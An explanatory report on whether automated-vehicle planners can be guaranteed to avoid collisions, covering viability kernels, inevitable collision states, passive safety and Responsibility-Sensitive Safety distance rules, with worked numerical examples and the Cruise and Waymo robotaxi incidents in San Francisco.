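# Whether an automated vehicle's planner can be guaranteed to stay in control in unpredictable traffic

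## What it means for a driving planner to stay in control

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system steers, accelerates and brakes. The planner is the part of that system that decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds, such as whether to change lane, when to brake for a junction, and which way to pass a parked van. It works among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose actions it cannot control or know in advance. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to establish when a moving machine in such surroundings is guaranteed to always have a way to avoid a collision. They call the automated vehicle being studied the ego vehicle.

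### The parts of a driving system

Most driving systems divide the work into four parts. Perception uses camera, lidar and radar data to estimate where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and how fast those objects are moving. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go. Planning uses both to compute a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point. Tracking control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects differences between the planned and measured motion.

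Two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, divide driving among separate components. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes Apollo as a set of sensing, planning and control components that pass messages to one another. Autoware has a mission planner for the route and a motion planner that takes in the predicted trajectories of other objects and the state of the traffic lights. Its steering controller then minimises path error, according to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). These functions are not always separate. Model predictive control, which Derajić (2026) describes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, merges planning and tracking by optimising a short trajectory, applying only its first command and then solving the problem again from the newly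 measured state. A neural network can also replace several components at once.

Planners compute a trajectory for the next few seconds and replace it within a fraction of a second. FrenetiX, a research planner, computes a new one at every control cycle, even when nothing calls for a change. The driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs 20 cycles a second, and perception takes about 16 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle. At that rate, a car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 75 cm per cycle. In a test from the same paper with perception cut to 5 cycles a second, a version that held its last command between updates collapsed. The car's safety depends on the whole sequence of plans, in particular on whether each plan leaves an acceptable next one.

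### Three meanings of control

In classical control theory, a system is controllable if some input can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. Stability, for a tracking controller, means that the deviation from the planned motion stays bounded. Neither property has anything to do with obstacles. If the plan runs at a constant 15 m/s through a wall, a stable controller may follow it to within ten centimetres and reach the wall on schedule. (The theory of discrete events, which turns up in proofs about planning software, has a definition of controllability of its own.)

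Car makers use the word in yet another sense. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, as stated in its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and the three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements must be. Controllability is the ability of "the persons involved" to avoid harm by reacting in time. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated-driving terms, explains that these persons can be the driver, the passengers or people near the vehicle. The classes run from C0 (controllable in general), such as a sudden jump in radio volume, to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), such as brake failure.

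Without a driver, the controllability rating loses most of its meaning, because nobody in the car can brake, although a pedestrian can still jump aside. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, write that analysts must then either assume the event is uncontrollable and accept the strict requirements that follow, or use another method and depart from the standard. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose filling the gap with two measurable quantities. One is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe condition before a fault becomes dangerous. The other is how well people outside can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They also want engineers to compare the fallback claimed at design time with the one achievable in a given scene, since the shoulder may be blocked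 when a vehicle designed to pull over needs it. This is a proposal to the standards bodies, and the revised vocabulary of ISO 26262 was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026).

Even a repaired rating would miss much of what matters for planning, because a planner that is working perfectly can still drive into a position with no way out. In their review *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) observe that ISO 26262 covers component failure but leaves out risks that arise from complicated surroundings when nothing in the vehicle is failing.

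A planner stays in control if it keeps the ego vehicle in controllable states, which are states from which the vehicle can still avoid a collision whatever other road users do within the stated assumptions. The rest of this report uses "controllable" only in this sense.

### States with a way out and states without one

The state x consists of the quantities that determine how the vehicle can move next, such as position, heading and speed. The control u consists of the commands, within the limits of the tyres, brakes and steering. A model f gives the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x, u). Let F be the set of collision states and C the set of all other states.

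A set S inside C is controlled invariant if the vehicle can stay in it forever by choosing its controls well:

∀x ∈ S ∃u(·) ∀t ≥ 0: x(t) ∈ S

In words, for every starting state in S there is a control signal that keeps the state in S at all later times. A parked car, in a world where nothing else moves, is a small example. The largest controlled invariant set inside C is the viability kernel, K. It contains every state from which at least one endless collision-free future exists:

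K = {x ∈ C : ∃u(·) ∀t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ C}

The states in C but outside K are inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) introduced the idea. A vehicle in such a state has not yet collided, but it eventually will, whatever trajectory it follows. In symbols, ∀u(·) ∃t ≥ 0: x(t) ∈ F. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) adds that a trajectory can stay in the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it cannot return and will fail within finite time.

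Braking towards a wall shows the difference. A car at speed v that can brake at a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 15 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 225/16, or 14.1 m, and takes 1.9 seconds. If the car is 10 m from the wall with no room to swerve, it has not crashed, and a check of distances alone would find 10 m of free road. But full braking only lowers the square of its speed from 225 to 225 − 160 = 65, so it hits the wall at about 8 m/s, 0.87 seconds later. If the car had been travelling at a steady 15 m/s, it passed its last controllable state 4.1 m earlier, roughly a quarter of a second or five planning cycles before. At 12.6 m/s, the same position would have been just controllable.

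The car is controllable in the classical sense throughout, so some input takes it from 15 m/s to a standstill exactly 10 m from the wall. But that input would make the car brake, pass through the wall, stop four metres beyond its face, and reverse to the target position. This satisfies the classical definition because the definition doesn't account for obstacles.

A car needs more distance to avoid an object that is approaching it. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) calculates the necessary distance for an object approaching head-on at constant speed w as (v + w)²/(2a). For a car at 15 m/s and an object at 5 m/s, the distance is 25 m. To avoid a collision, the car has to brake to a stop and then reverse at 5 m/s, which requires free road behind it.

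Most states that are currently collision-free can still be inevitable collision states. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed the viability kernel for miniature race cars on a fixed track, using a simplified car model and a fine grid of positions, headings and speeds. Only about 35 per cent of the states on the track were viable. From the rest, the car would inevitably leave the track, for instance because it was heading fast towards a nearby edge. A larger share of states is viable on ordinary roads at ordinary speeds, but a collision-free position there is still not necessarily safe.

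Zhao and colleagues point out that a system that wrongly judges a collision unavoidable may start preparing for impact while it could still steer clear, and one that wrongly judges a collision avoidable loses the time it had to prepare. A 2021 German law on automated driving sets priorities for cases of "unavoidable" damage, and applying them requires being able to identify those cases.

### Fixed trajectories and reacting strategies

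The model so far leaves out the choices of other road users. Including them gives ẋ = f(x, u, d), where d stands for their actions and D for the set of actions that the assumptions allow. The order in which the planner and the other road users choose their actions now matters.

One requirement is a single trajectory, fixed now, that avoids collision whatever the other road users do within D (∃u(·) ∀d(·)). A weaker requirement is a strategy, a rule that picks each next control based on what the others have done so far. A fixed trajectory is a strategy that doesn't use this information, so any state that meets the first requirement also meets the second, but the reverse does not hold.

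Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway with no shoulder, and a deer is standing 50 m ahead on the line between the lanes. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, so braking alone ends in an impact at 10 m/s. Moving 3 m sideways and straightening up again at the same acceleration takes about 1.2 seconds, or 37 m. Suppose also that the deer will bolt into one of the lanes and stay there. No fixed trajectory is guaranteed to avoid the deer, because it must commit to a lane and the deer may pick that one. A strategy can avoid it by waiting for up to 13 m, a little over 0.4 seconds, to see which way the deer goes, and then taking the other lane. This works only if the deer moves and the system detects the movement within that time.

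The definition of control also depends on what information each side has when it acts. Liniger and Lygeros distinguish the discriminating kernel, in which the controller can use the disturbance's current move, from the leadership kernel, in which it cannot. Derajić gives other agents the advantage by letting them react instantly to the robot's control, though they cannot anticipate it. This is the cautious convention, because whatever is safe against a well-informed opponent is also safe against a less informed one.

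A state is controllable if a strategy exists, but many practical methods search for one fixed emergency trajectory because a computer can check a single trajectory far more easily than every reply to every move. As a result, these methods classify some controllable states, like the one with the deer, as uncontrollable.

### Why a collision-free plan is not enough

A planner looks only a limited time ahead, so a plan that is free of collisions up to its last moment may still end in an inevitable collision state. If the car in the earlier example, travelling at 15 m/s, has a planner with a horizon of 0.8 seconds, the planner checks 12 m of road at constant speed. As long as the wall is more than 12 m away, a plan to continue at that speed passes every check. When the wall first comes within the horizon, it is 12 m away and the car needs 14.1 m to stop, so the car crashes even though each plan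 it followed was collision-free.

A three-second horizon solves the problem in this case, since the planner finds the wall at 45 m. Fraichard accepts that a horizon as long as the stopping time is sufficient in a static environment. He sees no sufficient finite horizon among moving objects, because the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future, and he concludes that safety in general requires reasoning over an infinite horizon.

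Planners compute finite plans, so the usual approach is to require the last state of each plan to lie in a controlled invariant set. If the current plan has N steps, then one cycle later the planner can drop the step it has already carried out, keep the other N − 1, and append a control that keeps the vehicle inside the set. The result is another valid plan, so the planner never runs out of them. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Liniger and Lygeros found that without it, the trajectory that made the most progress while staying on the race track often could not be continued.

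If nothing else moves, the simplest such set contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped in a free space. Every plan must then include a full stop, which is safe but rather cautious. The viability kernel would restrict the planner least, but computing it is hard enough to be its own research field. Derajić points out that in traffic the set also changes with every new observation, and the argument about dropping one step and appending another holds only if the old and new sets are compatible. For example, a car that appears from behind a truck can invalidate a plan that was sound 50 milliseconds earlier.

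### What a guarantee is

In this field a guarantee is a theorem with premises. Typically, the theorem is that a planner obeying a certain rule keeps the vehicle within K, and so free of collisions, provided that the vehicle starts in K and moves as the model f describes, the others keep within D, and the measured state is correct to within a stated error. Fraichard notes this limit in passing when he calls such a trajectory collision-free "with respect to the information about the environment which is available". Mathematics can settle whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but finding out whether they hold on a given road takes measurement.

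The race cars show that a planner can have a correct proof and still sometimes leave the track. Liniger and Lygeros prove that their planner always has a next plan "under the assumption of no model mismatch". The planner used a simplified car that changes speed instantly between segments, while the simulated car had realistic tyres. Each controller drove for 10,000 time steps, about 23 laps. Without a kernel, the car was off the track in 10 of those steps. With four versions of the kernel, the count was 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the laps were also faster. These counts are too small to rank the versions, and one of the more cautious versions had the count of 6. But they do show that the assumption sometimes failed, even on an empty track that never changed.

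The computed set can also differ from the set in the theorem. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed on a finite grid may include unsafe states.

A clean safety record can't replace the theorem, because other people may have prevented the collisions. Fraichard looked at museum tour-guide robots such as Rhino and Minerva, whose collision avoidance treated every moving visitor as a stationary object. They had run in crowds for long periods without noticeable trouble. He conjectured, as a provocation, that the visitors had avoided the robots, and that there could have been collisions among blind people. Human drivers also brake for automated cars, and a theorem may legitimately rely on this if D includes it as an assumption.

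The usefulness of a guarantee depends on D, the set of behaviors by other road users that it covers. Enlarging D covers more of what people really do, but it shrinks the set of controllable states because the ego vehicle must be able to handle more behaviors. If D contains everything that other road users could physically do, there may be no controllable states left in ordinary traffic.

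## Why no planner can be safe against everything others might do

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows how a planner runs out of controllable states on a busy motorway, using a drawing of a car surrounded by others. All three authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems.

### The boxed-in car

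An action is absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. Suppose an automated vehicle is in the middle of three lanes at 30 m/s, with one car ahead, one behind, and one 1.7 m away on each side. The driver on the left swerves towards it with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² and closes the gap in 1.1 seconds. If the automated vehicle holds its lane, the cars collide. If it moves right, it hits the car there. Braking at 8 m/s² drops it back by about 4.5 m in that time, roughly a car's length, but the driver on the left can brake just as hard and the driver behind may not brake at all. If it accelerates, the driver ahead can brake. The other drivers can counter every response, so even a planner that reacts instantly can't guarantee an escape.

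A vehicle might easily avoid any one of its neighbours alone and still be unable to avoid them all. Fraichard (2014) illustrates this in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* with a robot in a trash compactor that has two moving plates, one behind the other. From some positions the robot could escape either plate if it were the only one, but escaping the first leaves no time to escape the second. A planner that checks other road users one at a time can therefore miss an inevitable collision.

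Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a planner can't simply avoid such positions, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to them. Forbidding them, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Staying there wouldn't strictly meet their definition either, because another driver can back into a parked car.

The argument rules out absolute safety for a car among human drivers, but it does not mean that a collision is likely. People drive boxed in for hours without harm because the drivers around them do not want to hit them. The argument also assumes that the other vehicles are about as agile as the ego vehicle. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) cites an older proof that a robot can always avoid arbitrarily moving objects if its top speed is a certain multiple of theirs, but no car has that advantage over other cars.

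A planner can still be guaranteed safe against a smaller set D of behaviours by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules based on the assumption that others behave reasonably. Legal safety assumes that others obey the traffic rules. D can also stay wide if the guarantee is weaker than avoiding all collisions.

### What a full guarantee would take

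Fraichard set out three criteria for motion safety in 2007. When a robot decides how to move, it should consider its own dynamics and the future behaviour of the objects around it, and it should reason over an infinite time horizon. He derived the criteria for a robot with complete knowledge of the future because he reasoned that whatever is necessary with perfect information should also matter without it.

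He then checked the collision avoidance of robots already working among people, and every system failed at least one criterion. Automated forklifts and driverless shuttles on fixed routes allowed for their own braking distance but not for the obstacle's movement, and collisions happened. The museum guides already mentioned also ignored obstacle movement, as did Rackham, a guide robot in Toulouse that used a different method. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station, came closest to meeting the criteria. It accounted for its own dynamics and assumed that each person would continue at constant velocity, but it ignored any collision beyond a fixed time horizon.

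In traffic, the criterion about future behaviour is the hardest to meet, because a planner cannot know what other road users will do. It could assume one predicted path for each of them, but the guarantee lapses as soon as someone departs from the prediction. It could use probabilities, which let it minimise the risk of collision but not rule it out. Or it could use the reachable set, which is every place a road user could be at a given time. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s may be anywhere within 3 m of their starting point after one second and within 30 m after ten. Fraichard points out that these regions eventually cover the whole workspace, and every state then counts as an inevitable collision state.

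This argument is weaker than the one about the boxed-in car, which has no safe strategy at all. This argument shows only that no single trajectory, fixed now, is safe forever. A strategy can use later observations, which shrink the region again.

### Being at rest when a collision happens

Fraichard's answer is "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Passive safety guarantees only that if a collision happens, the ego vehicle will be at rest. Bouraine and colleagues give the formal version. Let u_b be a control that brings the vehicle to a halt at time t_b, possibly while steering. A state is passively safe if at least one such control avoids collision until the vehicle has stopped:

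∃u_b ∀d(·) ∀t ∈ [0, t_b): x(t) ∉ F

A vehicle is in a braking inevitable collision state if, whatever braking manoeuvre it performs, a collision may occur while it is still moving.

This definition improves on the original because the planner looks ahead only as far as the longest braking time it considers, so the reachable sets have little time to grow. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.25 seconds and 6.25 m. A pedestrian straight ahead who can run at 3 m/s covers at most 3.75 m in that time. The state is therefore passively safe with respect to this pedestrian if they are at least 10 m away, even if they run straight at the car.

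*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) turns the definition into a navigation method, PassAvoid, and proves that it works. At each time step, the program tries a sample of controls. It accepts a control if the robot can apply it for one step without a collision and will then still be in a passively safe state. The robot starts at rest, and the sample always includes the first step of a braking manoeuvre that the program has already checked, so an acceptable control is always available. This property is called recursive feasibility. New observations do not break it, because the growing regions already include everywhere the others could have gone since the last check. The program also treats the edge of the robot's view as a row of possible moving objects, which covers someone emerging from behind a truck. The proof assumes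 correct sensing and an upper limit on everyone's speed.

If every moving object is passively safe, no collisions happen, because at least one object in any collision must be moving. But a robot can also be passively safe by stopping forever. In their simulations, Bouraine and colleagues had to bias the choice of controls towards ones that kept the robot moving.

The faster a car travels, the more room it needs for passive safety. When it passes a pedestrian at a sideways distance g, the pedestrian can reach it in g/w seconds, where w is their top speed. The car needs v/a seconds to stop, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. Passive safety therefore requires v ≤ a·g/w. With a gap of 1 m and a pedestrian who might run at 3 m/s, the limit is 2.7 m/s, or just under 10 km/h. At 50 km/h the car would have to leave 5.2 m. The boxed-in car falls far short of passive safety, because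 it needs 3.75 seconds to stop from 30 m/s and its neighbour can hit it in 1.1 seconds. On a motorway, then, a planner cannot guarantee even passive safety unless it also makes assumptions about the other drivers. Passive safety suits slow machines best, and Fraichard reports in the magazine *ERCIM News* that several autonomous vehicles have used it.

### Leaving others room to stop

Passive safety keeps a moving automated vehicle from hitting a pedestrian, though the pedestrian may still walk into it once it has stopped. It assures passengers that their car will not drive into anything, but a truck can still hit the stopped car. It can also increase the danger to a following driver.

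Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 15 m behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 14.1 m. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the following car needs 33.75 m to stop and hits the ego vehicle at 7.5 m/s. The ego vehicle has been at rest for over a third of a second by then, so it still meets a guarantee that it will stop before any collision.

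Fraichard describes a stronger level, passive friendly safety, which he credits to earlier work with Macek and others. It requires the ego vehicle to be at rest and the other party to have had time to stop or avoid the collision. In the example, the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 6 m/s² if the driver behind is to stop in time, so it needs at least 18.75 m of road. If a pedestrian is standing 16 m ahead, no rate of braking in a straight line protects both the pedestrian and the driver behind. The planner has to prevent that situation earlier, by slowing down when someone follows too closely.

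This stronger level helps a following driver who is paying attention, and so indirectly helps the passengers. It also gives a pedestrian time to notice the car and step back. It doesn't protect anyone from a driver who isn't looking, because the definition requires only that the other party could have avoided the collision. Fraichard assumes that the others can perceive the vehicle and are not hostile.

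### When standing still is not safe

Under the formal definition, a robot at rest is always passively safe, and Bouraine and colleagues note that this holds even if it is already in a collision. A related industry concept is the minimal risk condition, the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that the name overstates the requirement. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk is not the lowest available.

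The remaining risk depends on the place and the traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 m to stop from 50 km/h on a city street, but 120 m from 108 km/h on a fast road. If a car stops in its lane just past a bend with 80 m of visibility, only the driver on the city street can stop in time. A car on the hard shoulder is in less danger from traffic, but reaching the shoulder takes another manoeuvre, which has its own risks.

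On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and he advises readers to assume that both put the company in the best possible light. The robotaxi's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. When she entered its lane, she was 6.6 m ahead and it was travelling at 8.2 m/s. Exponent found that braking at that instant would have avoided hitting her, so by its estimate the state was still controllable. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 8.3 m/s.

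The car stopped with her underneath. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision, so about a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s before wheel slip caused by her body triggered another stop. Without the slip, it might have continued for up to 30 m. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and described the defect as a car trying to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. NHTSA also found that two of Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging.

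The car would have done best to stay where it was, in the middle of a traffic lane. A rule that every movement must be collision-free could not have protected the pedestrian, because the car's model of the scene did not include the person underneath. Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision and not move until the position of every vulnerable person is certain.

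On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

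SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the outage between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve. One stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire unit on its way to an active fire, and others held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

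The accounts from Waymo and the city do not describe these stops as collisions, and a stationary car satisfies passive safety however long it waits. But the stops harmed people who needed the road, whom the definition of passive safety does not consider. The harm also grew with the number of cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the company had an "operational management failure".

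Most remedies so far are outside the planner. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't have to ask for help at dark signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). That fix applies only to traffic lights. During a storm on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo paused its San Francisco service that day after several cars caused traffic jams at flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

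## Safe-distance rules built on assumptions about other drivers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses assumptions about other drivers to calculate how much distance an automated vehicle must keep from them. It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a version of that duty that a computer can check, partly because they calculated that proving an automated vehicle safe enough through driving alone would take about 30 billion miles.

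### Five rules and a following distance

Any driving instructor would recognise the five rules of RSS:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule has the simplest formula. One car follows another in a single lane, and neither reverses. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The following car takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

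d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most that the rear car accelerates during that time
- b_min, the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards
- b_max, the hardest braking that the front car might apply

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

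A situation is dangerous if the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car must then make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The car starts from rest with a safe gap, and it cannot collide while the gap stays safe, because the gap would first have to shrink below d_min. When the gap is about to become unsafe, it equals d_min, which by definition is enough for the car to respond and stop in time even if the front car brakes at b_max. The car therefore avoids a collision until the gap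 is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it waits for a safe gap. In both cases it returns to a safe situation, and the same argument applies again. The rule thus keeps the car in a controlled invariant set.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is sufficient if b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

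In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the safe-distance formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², approaches a lorry travelling at 10 m/s, which can brake at only 2 m/s². If the car takes half a second to respond and does not accelerate during that time, the formula gives a gap of 10 m. The car would hit the lorry at a relative speed of 8 m/s while both were still braking, even though their calculated stopping positions do not overlap. They add a condition for such cases, which raises the gap in this example to 15.3 m.

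### Checking each neighbour separately

A planner can apply the rules to one neighbour at a time. On a multi-lane road, each car ahead sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the planner uses the lowest. With ten neighbours, it does ten short calculations instead of searching through the combinations of what ten drivers might do.

Checking each obstacle separately can miss an inevitable collision, as with the robot in the trash compactor. RSS avoids this problem because its basic rules never require a car to speed up, so braking for one neighbour does not break a duty to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a front car also had to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, it might have to speed up for one neighbour and brake for another at the same time.

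The duty to avoid a rear-end collision therefore falls on the driver behind. If that driver neglects it, the ego vehicle can follow every rule and still get hit.

### How the parameters set the distance

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m during the response time, reaching 31 m/s. It then brakes at b_min and needs another 120.1 m to stop. The front car brakes at b_max and stops in 56.25 m. The gap must be at least 79.1 m, or about 2.6 seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

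If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m. The gap is then 11.25 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the front car's braking was false. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies the company's RSS software library, puts the braking of modern cars at up to 12 m/s², so this premise can fail with an ordinary car on a dry road.

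A designer can assume harder braking by the front car, at the cost of a larger gap:

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Gap if own braking is at least 4 m/s² | Gap if own braking is at least 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 39.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 90.4 m | 50.3 m |
| 12 m/s² | 97.9 m | 57.8 m |
| Stops instantly | 135.4 m | 95.3 m |

Raising the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the required gap by about 40 m, while assuming that the front car can brake at 12 m/s² instead of 8 lengthens it by less than 19 m. But whether the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² depends on its tyres, its brakes and the road surface. If it follows 39.1 m behind the front car and then manages only 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the front car at about 17.9 m/s.

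The acceleration term also increases the required distance. For city traffic at 50 km/h with a response time of two seconds, Intel calculates that allowing for an acceleration of 4 m/s² doubles the distance from 40 to about 80 m. German drivers commonly keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 25 m here. If a car leaves 80 m in a city, other cars will repeatedly pull into the gap.

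Even so, the formula detects a danger that simpler checks miss. Automatic emergency braking commonly uses the time to contact, the gap divided by the relative speed. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's proposal to add RSS to human-driven cars, gives the example of a car travelling at 36 km/h, 3 cm behind another at the same speed. The relative speed is zero, so the check detects no danger. RSS requires a gap of 14.1 m with the first set of values above.

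Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters so that every driver can rely on the same assumptions. The limits would then bind the front car as well as the rear car. Under the proper response to a dangerous situation, the front car may not brake harder than b_max, even if a pedestrian has stepped out ahead of it. Intel questions whether anyone could tolerate a legal limit on braking below what the brakes can physically do. Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes.

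### What recorded traffic shows

Some researchers choose parameters that reproduce ordinary driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets b_min at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches the German rule of thumb. With the paper's full set of values, the RSS distance at 100 km/h is 48 m, compared with 50 m under the rule of thumb.

The Federal Highway Administration's *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) fitted a car-following model to US traffic, which gave a time gap of 1.46 seconds for small vehicles and 1.53 seconds for automated ones, plus a standstill gap of about 3.6 m. At 30 m/s, the total gap would be about 48 m for small vehicles and 50 m for automated ones, well below the 79.1 m in the example but above the 39.1 m. Whether such driving meets the RSS rule therefore depends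 largely on how hard one assumes the cars can brake.

Other studies tune RSS for safety. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* reports that Xu and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to adjust RSS to safety-critical car-following events from a naturalistic driving study in Shanghai. The adjusted model was safer than both the original and the human drivers. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) concludes from several calibration studies, including one by Xu, that parameters matching average drivers can be too lax in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones.

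*SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting traffic, instead estimates surrounding vehicles' acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements. This makes the limits less conservative but weakens the worst-case argument, because a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still brake at 10 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

Drivers often break safe-distance rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied one with a one-second reaction time to recorded German traffic and found that drivers were too close about 8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind, in both the German and Chinese recordings. An earlier study that left out the reaction time had found far fewer violations. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public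 motion dataset and found that just over half of the drivers strictly followed its safe-distance rule, while most of the others broke it only slightly. Some of the worst apparent violations were data errors, such as two detected vehicles that overlapped.

These percentages don't measure how often the RSS guarantee fails. A car ahead that follows its own leader too closely breaks no premise of the ego vehicle's proof, as long as it doesn't brake harder than b_max. But tailgaters and drivers who cut in do expose the ego vehicle to collisions that the proof excludes. Researchers have to directly measure movements such as braking to find out how often a premise fails. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for four scenarios and derives limits on road users' movement whose rate of occurrence can be measured.

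### Sideways movement and junctions

Cars constantly drift a little within their lanes, so the lateral rule ignores small fluctuations. The sideways gap between two cars is safe if both can accelerate towards each other during their response times, then stop moving sideways, and still be a set margin apart.

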